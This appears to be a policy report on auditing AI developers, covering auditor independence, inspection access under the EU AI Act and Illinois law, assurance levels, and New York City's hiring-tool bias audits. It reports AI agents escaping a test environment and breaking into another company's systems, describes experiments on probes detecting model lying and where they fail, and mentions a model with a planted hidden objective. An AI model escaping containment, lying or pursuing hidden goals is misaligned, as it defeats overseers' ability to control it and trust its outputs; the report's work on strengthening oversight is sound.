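Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

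Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so recruiting more honest firms cannot fully explain the difference. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another). The fall was modest, but it came from changing only the audits, and the worst polluters accounted for most of it.

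The trial tested the four changes largely as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Gujarat's auditors had official approval, but that did not keep them honest while the factories chose and paid them. The Illinois ban on result-based pay would not have fixed this, because a factory that disliked its readings could hire a different auditor the following year.

Illinois could copy the Gujarat system by having every large developer pay into a state fund and letting a public agency assign the auditors. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement, in which makers of generic drugs pay the FDA yearly fees for their facilities but do not choose the investigator. Assigning auditors at random would make little difference with only a few AI auditors available, but the agency, rather than the developer, could still choose among them.

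Rechecking would be harder to copy, because a judgment that a developer has "substantially complied" with its own rules is much harder to repeat than a chimney measurement or a test on a stored copy of a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. However, the Under Secretary would decide when to do so, whereas an auditor in Gujarat knew that engineers might recheck any reading.

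*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when one of them had audited the same factory before. The study was observational, so the factories in each group may have differed in other ways, but the finding about payment agrees with the one from Gujarat.

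### Sending the same investigator back

Familiarity can also affect inspectors whom the company does not pay. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspections of medical device factories with the factories' later product recalls. It found that inspection results gave some warning of recalls, but that inspections became less effective when the same investigator kept returning to the same plant. This supports rotating investigators. An investigator who has approved a process twice may look at it less closely the third time, or may be reluctant to admit having missed something.

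The study is a limited guide to auditing AI developers. The FDA did not assign its investigators at random, and it may have sent some back to plants they knew had problems. Experience of a site may also matter more at an AI developer, where a new auditor could spend weeks learning how the training systems and approval committees work. Auditors who were replaced every year might never learn enough to examine them in depth.

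One compromise comes from financial auditing, where US rules make the lead partner on a public company's audit step down after five years but let the firm stay. An AI audit firm could likewise keep its technical specialists on a client while changing the person who signs the report. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires this rotation, although the federal regulations could add it for verifiers. Rotation matters most for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for long periods and get to know its staff well.

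### Whether enough qualified assessors exist

Rotation, waiting periods and strict conflict-of-interest rules all shrink an already small pool of assessors. A September 2026 opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X compared the danger to a bridge-inspection system with only three qualified firms and nine-month waits, where the shortage would keep bridges from opening just as a ban would. The piece argues that rich companies could keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a small laboratory ran out of money waiting for an inspection.

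The FRONTIER Act's thresholds partly address this concern. A laboratory with a dozen engineers would spend far too little to need even the yearly audit, as the newsletter partly acknowledges. The audit and verification duties also don't require a developer to wait for a favorable report before releasing a model, so a shortage of assessors would mostly delay oversight rather than products.

However, the bill has a gap that affects the very largest companies. Their duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. If that verifier then took one client and had no room for more, the other developers would still have to hire one. The section on verifiers contains no exemption for a company that cannot find one, and the penalty is up to $1 million a day. A waiver would solve this, as long as the developer had to show that it had asked every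 licensed verifier.

The newsletter also suggests publishing waiting times and letting a developer carry valid evidence from one assessor to the next, so that changing firms does not mean repeating a year's work. Developers could then more easily leave a slow assessor, but also a strict one. The newsletter acknowledges that developers might shop for agreeable assessors and proposes testing assessors' performance regularly, which is close to what the Gujarat trial did.

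Under the bill, GAO would report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. The newsletter objects, with some justification, that these reports would start late, since the first would not be due until a year after the law passed.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly. They recommend an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties, and would let firms form consortia or subcontract work they cannot do alone. The FRONTIER Act would also allow subcontracting, but subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier, and the verifier would remain fully responsible for the work. Sharing work in these ways should help, because few organizations are likely to have experts on biological weapons, computer security and corporate governance all on staff.

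It is less clear that the new recruits could be independent. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or tested models under contract with those companies. The EU's review of recent contracts would reveal many of these connections, and if the Commission disqualified everyone who had one, it might have hardly anyone left to appoint. It makes more sense to require disclosure and closer checking for past contracts, and to reserve outright bans for current financial ties and pay that depends on the result.

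Recruiting more auditors would not by itself make deeper audits feasible. Qualified auditors are scarce, but there are also few developers to audit, so a few competent teams could cover them all. The shortage is a good reason to phase in the audit requirement and fund training early, but not to go without outside checks.

Illinois will be the first to face the problem of finding enough competent auditors. Every large developer will need one in January 2028, and a company that becomes a large developer later will have 90 days to find one. Because the state does not license or register auditors, it may not learn whether there are enough until the first reports arrive.

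## Deciding when to inspect and what inspectors may see

Even a competent and independent auditor can miss a serious problem by arriving too late or seeing only part of the company. The EU lets officials examine a model in depth but sets no schedule for inspections, whereas Illinois requires yearly audits but lets the developer put conditions on how the auditor reads its records.

### Yearly, triggered and continuous checks

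A yearly audit is easy to plan and suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as the powers of its safety committee, but it suits the models much less well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that frontier companies go roughly 110 days between major releases. At that pace, a developer that released a model on 31 January, the day its auditor signed the yearly report, would release others around 21 May, 8 September and 27 December, all before the next report. If the May model should not have been released, the auditor might not say so until more than eight months later.

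The company changes between audits too. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth on that scale creates teams that last year's auditor never met and approval procedures that no outsider has checked.

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted, a large developer can revise its frontier AI framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could loosen a danger threshold the month after an audit, and the next auditor would judge its conduct after the change by the looser threshold. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, but the release does not move up the next audit.

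Drug regulators carry out some inspections in response to events, such as a run of complaints or an application to sell a new drug. AI law has few such triggers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, a new release does not oblige the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, to start an evaluation, and the office must consult a board of member states before starting one.

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency and the attorney general must review these reports, but the law's section on incidents does not provide for an extra audit in response.

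The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, although a thief could keep a stolen model for months before using it to hurt anyone. California's definition is similar. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's definition did not cover the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. A law that sent in inspectors only after a reportable incident would have missed this breach, one of the year's most serious failures. Better triggers would be any theft of weights and any unauthorized entry by a model into somebody else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

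The remaining option is to watch the company continuously, through either embedded evaluators or software that monitors its systems. Automated monitoring can catch a change within hours, and it spares staff repeated requests for the same logs. But Gomez and colleagues warn that it is expensive to build, needs skills that auditors often lack, and collects large amounts of sensitive data. Somebody also has to check that the monitoring software works.

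More frequent audits also take time away from safety testing, because the people who answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who run the tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving quarterly or half-yearly audits for the areas of highest risk and for the period after a serious incident. For sudden problems, they recommend a rapid review that gives limited assurance in six to eight weeks, which is short enough to finish before the next major model comes out.

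Brundage and colleagues would time inspections by how quickly the thing being inspected changes. Auditors would examine governance and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the model's day-to-day behavior. They would list the conditions each conclusion depended on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse if those changed. This design is better than a yearly audit alone, but it is hard to decide which changes are large enough to matter, because developers adjust their models constantly and there is no agreed threshold. Illinois could start more simply by keeping the yearly audit and adding a rapid review of each major release.

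### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission spelled out the access that Article 92 allows in its implementing regulation of 20 July 2026. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may ask for several kinds of access:

- *APIs*: evaluators question the model as a customer's software would.
- *Source code*: they read the programs around the model, which could show how a safety filter decides what to block.
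- *Model weights*: they can study the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.
- *Hosting infrastructure*: they examine the systems that run the model, for example to check that the version under test is the one customers use.
- *System state*: they inspect and change the model's working state during a test, perhaps to see how it behaves without a safeguard.

Evaluators can be given as much access as the company's own employees have, and the regulation does not set that as the limit. This matters because employees may be able to use a version of the model without the filters that restrict the public. An evaluator with only the public version could learn that the filters usually work, but not how dangerous the model would be if they failed.

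The regulation also covers cases where a developer grants access too restricted to be useful, such as a few questions an hour when an evaluation needs 50,000 answers. The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, and the developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the logs could reveal the test questions. A developer that saw them could train the model to answer them safely without making it any safer in general. However, security teams use such logs to notice when an intruder has taken over an account. The regulation allows the order only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could reconcile the two aims by keeping the logs itself during the test.

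The Commission can request only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and it must specify the components it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It therefore needs to know a good deal about the developer's systems before it asks. Article 92 allows a preliminary "structured dialogue" in which the company can explain its internal testing and safeguards, but an official who relies on that explanation may never learn about a tool the company leaves out.

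Developers had warning that access could extend to weights and hosting infrastructure. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the March 2026 draft already listed both. They remained in the final text after a public consultation.

### Whether officials can enter the premises

The AI Act does not appear to let the Commission enter a developer's premises to evaluate a general-purpose model. Article 92 does not mention entry. The implementing regulation refers to "internal access" without defining it, and a lawyer might argue that this includes visiting the developer's office. That argument looks weak, because implementing rules can only set out how the Commission uses powers the act already gives it. The Commission could examine the hosting infrastructure over a secure connection without visiting the data center.

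The answer may be different for a finished product such as a chatbot, which the act calls an AI system. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for overseeing systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). *Article 75a* gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on sale.

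Those powers probably include entry. Before the July amendments, Article 75 of the *EU AI Act* tied them to Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which allows authorities to inspect business premises. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports that one of the member states' drafts of the amendments would have given the AI Office access to "premises, documents, employees and data" during physical inspections. That draft was not the final law. Officials using this route would check the product against the rules for AI systems, not evaluate the model for catastrophic risk.

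The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is much clearer. Article 69 lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter any of the company's buildings, land or vehicles (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). They may also examine and copy the company's records in any medium (*Article 69*, an online copy of the provision) and, according to a related regulation on EUR-Lex, question any member of staff.

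| Power | AI Act, evaluating a model | DSA, inspecting a very large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Question staff on site | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Examine and copy records on site | Not mentioned; the Commission requests documents instead | Yes |
| Test the technology directly | Yes, up to employee-level access and beyond | Not part of the entry power |

The Commission could therefore inspect a social media company's offices to investigate its platform, but apparently could not inspect an AI laboratory to evaluate its most powerful model. The lack of inspection power matters most when a company is hiding something, such as an unreleased model that officials do not know to ask for. Questioning staff in person also makes it harder for a legal department to prepare every answer in advance. The EU could fix this by copying Article 69 into the part of the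 AI Act that covers general-purpose models.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

The yearly Illinois audit covers the duties in Section 10 of the act, which include the frontier AI framework, the reports on new models, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the audit does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

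The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, so the phrase should cover documents such as committee minutes, test results and approval records. It is less clear whether it covers the model itself. Section 10 does not mention running tests or interviewing staff, or specify who decides what is necessary. If the two sides disagree, the auditor can resign or record the problem in the report's description of the information reviewed.

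The developer may also control how the auditor reads the material. To protect trade secrets, computer security, national security or public safety, it can:

- restrict note-taking
- restrict copying
- stop the auditor from keeping or removing documents
- require the auditor to read them on company premises
- impose confidentiality

Requiring auditors to read the most sensitive files on site is a reasonable precaution, but banning notes could seriously weaken the audit. An auditor comparing 30 test reports with 30 approval decisions would have to do much of the comparison from memory. A second auditor would also struggle to recheck the work without a record of the first one's reasoning.

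The act also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors are normally expected to document the evidence for their conclusions. A developer that banned notes could make this impossible, and the act does not specify which rule would prevail. A workable compromise would let the auditor write full notes and leave them on site in a sealed file that the developer could not read or destroy. The FDA was far less accommodating when the Tianjin company tried to set its own limits.

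### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues list what the auditor must see at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level requires more access than the one below, in addition to everything that level requires. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level and typical length | What the auditor must see | What the audit can catch | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
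| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on and off; an organization chart, written statements and key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that are hard to elicit; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
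| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Records that reveal tampering; computing hardware; facilities at short notice, with several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

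At AAL-1, the auditor could truthfully report finding no sign that a model helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but that finding would be based only on a few weeks of testing through an API. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to check that they happened as described, and verifies that the model under examination is the one customers use, since the company could otherwise hand over a safer version.

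Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Cost is not a strong objection for the companies that Illinois covers, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer just above the state's $500 million threshold. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a developer may replace the model before an audit lasting several months is finished.

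Neither the EU nor the Illinois rules match a single level. The Commission can obtain technical access that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-3, but only for the model under evaluation, and Article 92 does not provide for interviews with staff. An Illinois auditor should be able to see many of the company records needed for AAL-2 but may get no technical access. The Commission and an Illinois auditor could therefore each miss things that the other would find.

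An audit needs evidence of a company's practices as well as its paperwork, because good paperwork can hide bad practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had written policies for risks and incidents, but attackers got in through known weaknesses it had failed to fix. An auditor who read only the policies would probably have approved of them.

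Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced visits for AAL-4, but inspections of US drug factories are always unannounced. AI auditors don't need to wait for secure hardware and new cryptography before making such visits. Inspectors would learn less from a surprise visit to an AI company than from one to a factory, but they could still find out who has access to an unreleased model and whether staff follow the security rules.

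### The Goyal, Cen and Ho experiments

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who sees more of a model judges it better. They simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access (how far the auditor could see into the model), data (how many questions or replies the auditor had to work with), and computing power for analyzing that data.

The simulated auditor was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers and then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. At the next level it received the numerical scores behind the output, and after that the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between a question and its answer. The researchers measured computing power by the probe's size. They ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random settings,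 on three audit tasks.

| Audit task | What the probe had to decide | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 questions per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 questions per model | 500 to 100,000 |
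| Lying | Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** The classifiers sorted made-up cases into two categories, as a screening tool might accept or reject applicants. Seeing inside the model reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 would mean the model treated the two groups in completely opposite ways. Asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a pattern in the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

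In the manipulation task, the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a similar case that had the opposite result. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of questions. Access to the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More questions helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

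The false answers were plausible on their own, so seeing that they were answers to a different question required access to the model's internal workings. A developer could try to fake those workings too, but faking several consistent layers of calculation is harder than faking one yes or no.

For the third task, lying, the researchers used existing transcripts in which four publicly available models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 replies and that one layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. With 3,000 replies and that layer, it scored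 0.98.

Full access helped far more with Mistral than with Gemma, because the probe scored only 0.78 on Mistral from the text alone, compared with 0.91 on Gemma. A legal minimum for access based on tests of one model might therefore be too low for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model chose a different answer under pressure than it usually did, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had become too specialized. They may have learned to detect the effects of being told to lie rather than lying itself.

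Goyal and colleagues conclude that the rules for an audit should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. If a company will not show auditors the inside of its model, the auditors might accept more questions and more computing power instead. This is useful for a fairness audit, but it would not have worked in the manipulation test, where no amount of extra data made up for seeing only the final prediction. Auditors should therefore be most reluctant to accept less access when they suspect that the company is misleading them.

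The experiments are much better evidence about how resources can interact than about how much access an auditor of a frontier developer needs. Going by their published layer sizes, the classifiers in the first two tasks had 865 parameters each, so the largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it was auditing, an advantage no auditor of a frontier model will have. The language models in the third task were more realistic, but they were public models answering simple questions.

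The researchers also knew the correct answer to every test question, while a real auditor has no labeled collection of a developer's lies to learn from. Their main charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, so a typical audit with the same resources would probably do worse. But a cleverer method might do better, and the researchers present their results as a minimum for what each set of resources can achieve.

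The biggest omission is the company itself, because the simulated auditors never had to find an undisclosed model, read a safety committee's minutes or interview an engineer. They also did not work with model weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which one team had a language model's weights and training data while another could only use its API. Only the team with deeper access discovered the hidden objective that the model's creators had given it. This is only one exercise, but it suggests that deeper access can reveal problems that a small probe would miss.

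### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have a serious argument for limiting access, because every additional person or computer with access gives an attacker another way to steal a model's weights. The weights may have cost a great deal to produce, and the company cannot get them back once a thief has copied them. The theft would also harm the public, because the thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or to work on weapons.

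Even limited access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used only an API to work out features of a model's design or extract some of its training data. Detailed descriptions of safety filters could help someone get around them. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law may restrict access to some data, that export controls may limit what foreign auditors can see, and that an auditor with several clients might let one company's secrets reach another.

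This argument is strongest for the weights and detailed security plans, and much weaker for records of how the company makes decisions, such as committee minutes. Gomez and colleagues consider organization charts, governance rules and board minutes the clearest case for unrestricted access, since a leak would mostly cause embarrassment.

Auditors can also study weights without taking a copy, by running their tests on the developer's own machines and leaving with only the results. Similarly, companies planning a merger often put sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated workspace where a small team can read them. Members of that team stay out of business decisions in which they could use what they learned. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting this arrangement for AI audits and dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

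Gomez and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, could read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models only for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. Time limits reduce the chance of a large leak, but they can also stop an evaluator from following up on something unexpected.

A more technical option is the secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data private even while the chip is working on it. In principle, an evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. So far they have tested only small systems that were not in commercial use, so the method cannot yet replace on-site audits.

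Legal duties back up the technical measures. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have suitable security arrangements, which the expert must maintain throughout the appointment. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to face contractual liability and professional penalties if they leak information. These duties give auditors a strong reason to be careful, but they cannot undo a theft, so technical limits on copying matter more than confidentiality agreements for protecting model weights.

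The harder question is who decides whether a security limit is justified. In the EU, the Commission sets the terms of access, and the developer may not add constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. In Illinois, the developer sets the terms, even though it has an interest in what the auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues propose that such disputes go to quick, independent mediation, and that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion if the company still refuses access without a good reason. Illinois could adopt both ideas without giving auditors copies of any material.

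## Inspecting AI systems where they are used

Even a thorough audit of a developer covers only what the developer controls. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its tests show that the scores are fair. Those tests could be honest and complete and still miss problems that arise when customers use the tool. One employer might interview everyone above 40 and another only those above 85, where the gap between men's and women's interview rates could be much wider. A hospital might use the tool to screen nurses, although the firm tested it on office workers. A recruiter who is supposed to review every rejection might have 600 to review by Friday, too many to consider carefully. A manager might later use the same scores to choose whom to lay off, a use the firm never intended.

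The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July, notes in its preamble that harmful bias can result from the actions of deployers as well as providers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organization that uses it.

### What EU authorities can demand

The AI Act's strictest rules on finished systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. They can investigate a hospital that uses a system as well as the company that made it, because the "operators" in *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include deployers.

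The authorities have several ways of getting information:

- *Documents and data*: under *Article 74*, providers must give officials full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets they used to train, validate and test it. This can include remote access.
- *Source code*: officials must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the rules. They must also have exhausted the checks they can make using the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.
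- *Visits*: Article 14 of the EU's product-checks law, Regulation 2019/1020, lets authorities enter business premises and carry out inspections without notice.

Visits are especially useful for checking deployments. A provider's test data can show how the system treated the people in the tests, but not how a hospital's staff use it or how often they overrule it. Officials have to learn that from the hospital, by reading its records and talking to its staff. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, and officials can check both during a visit.

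Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An official inspecting an employer today could check for banned practices but could not fault it for failing to supervise a hiring tool.

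Even after those dates, the new requirements will not apply to many older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore don't have to rebuild existing products, but they also have a reason to release a hiring tool by November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

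### Who supervises which system

The AI Office alone is responsible for AI systems built on a model made by the same provider or by another company in its group. It is not responsible for unrelated organizations that use these systems. The office's enforcement powers over the systems have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

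| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an unrelated organization using it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or hiring tool from the company that made the underlying model | AI Office | National authority |
| Hiring tool that a software firm built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| AI in a medical device | National authority | National authority |
| AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | National authority |

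As further exceptions, national authorities keep oversight of AI systems for critical infrastructure, courts, police, border agencies and some financial services, even if one company made both the model and the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The amended act expressly allows AI Office officials to enter an operator's business premises and examine its books and data. The premises must be in the EU, so officials could visit a US developer's Dublin office but not its San Francisco headquarters. The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection. It must explain the purpose to the provider when it carries out the inspection, but the act does not require it to warn the provider in advance. It can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

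This division could slow an investigation. Suppose a French employer uses a hiring tool made by the developer of its underlying model, and rejected applicants complain. The French authority can examine how the employer set the cut-off score, but if it suspects a fault in the tool, it has to ask the AI Office to investigate the developer. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

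### New York City's bias audits

The EU's duties for high-risk systems have no track record yet, but New York City has required audits of deployed hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, says the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion.

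An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool (Thrift, 2026, *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*). Candidates can ask to be assessed another way, but the employer usually does not have to agree. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

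The auditor starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring. Dividing that rate by the rate for the most successful group gives the impact ratio. For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Here is an invented example with 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
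|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |
| All men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| All women | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |

Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice needs investigating. The tool passes when the auditor compares all women with all men, and it would also pass, with a ratio of 0.85, if the auditor compared all Black applicants with all white ones. Its ratio falls below 0.8 only for Black women. To catch such cases, auditors must report ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined.

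The calculation is simple to check, but it does not show whether a tool finds capable workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group. The audit also does not cover age or disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, a bias that a Local Law 144 audit would not have measured.

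Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few people can distort a small group's percentages. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

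A more basic weakness is that an audit may reveal little about the employer that posts it. Employers using the same vendor's tool may pool their data, as long as each contributes its own. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants to analyze, but the average could hide an employer with an unusually harsh cut-off score. Some employers posted the same report as their vendor, although each was supposed to publish its own, and such a report is closer to an evaluation of the product than a check on how an employer uses it.

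The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 for some group complies if it publishes the figure, although the result could help someone sue the employer under other laws.

### What happened when people looked for the audits

*Null Compliance* tested whether an ordinary job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

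The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent the whole job market. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

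It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study could not show that any of them were. Some might not have used these tools at all. Others might have used them in a way that fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other factor
- uses its output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

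An employer needs an audit if it gives the tool's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49%, but not if it splits the weight evenly, even though a low score could get an applicant rejected in either case. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so when an audit is missing, they cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Employers often used this latitude. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The city had originally proposed a broader rule, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The co-founder of an auditing company said many employers argued that their tool fell outside the definition because it did not entirely replace human decisions. That argument is wrong if the tool's score counts for more than any other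 factor, but nobody routinely checked whether it did.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that line. Some auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers' inquiry and may have stopped using the tool in the city.

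Employers had a reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they did. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The law had one apparent benefit. An employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere.

Public audits remained rare after the first few months. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

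The State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department had surveyed 32 companies and identified one violation. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at those companies that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

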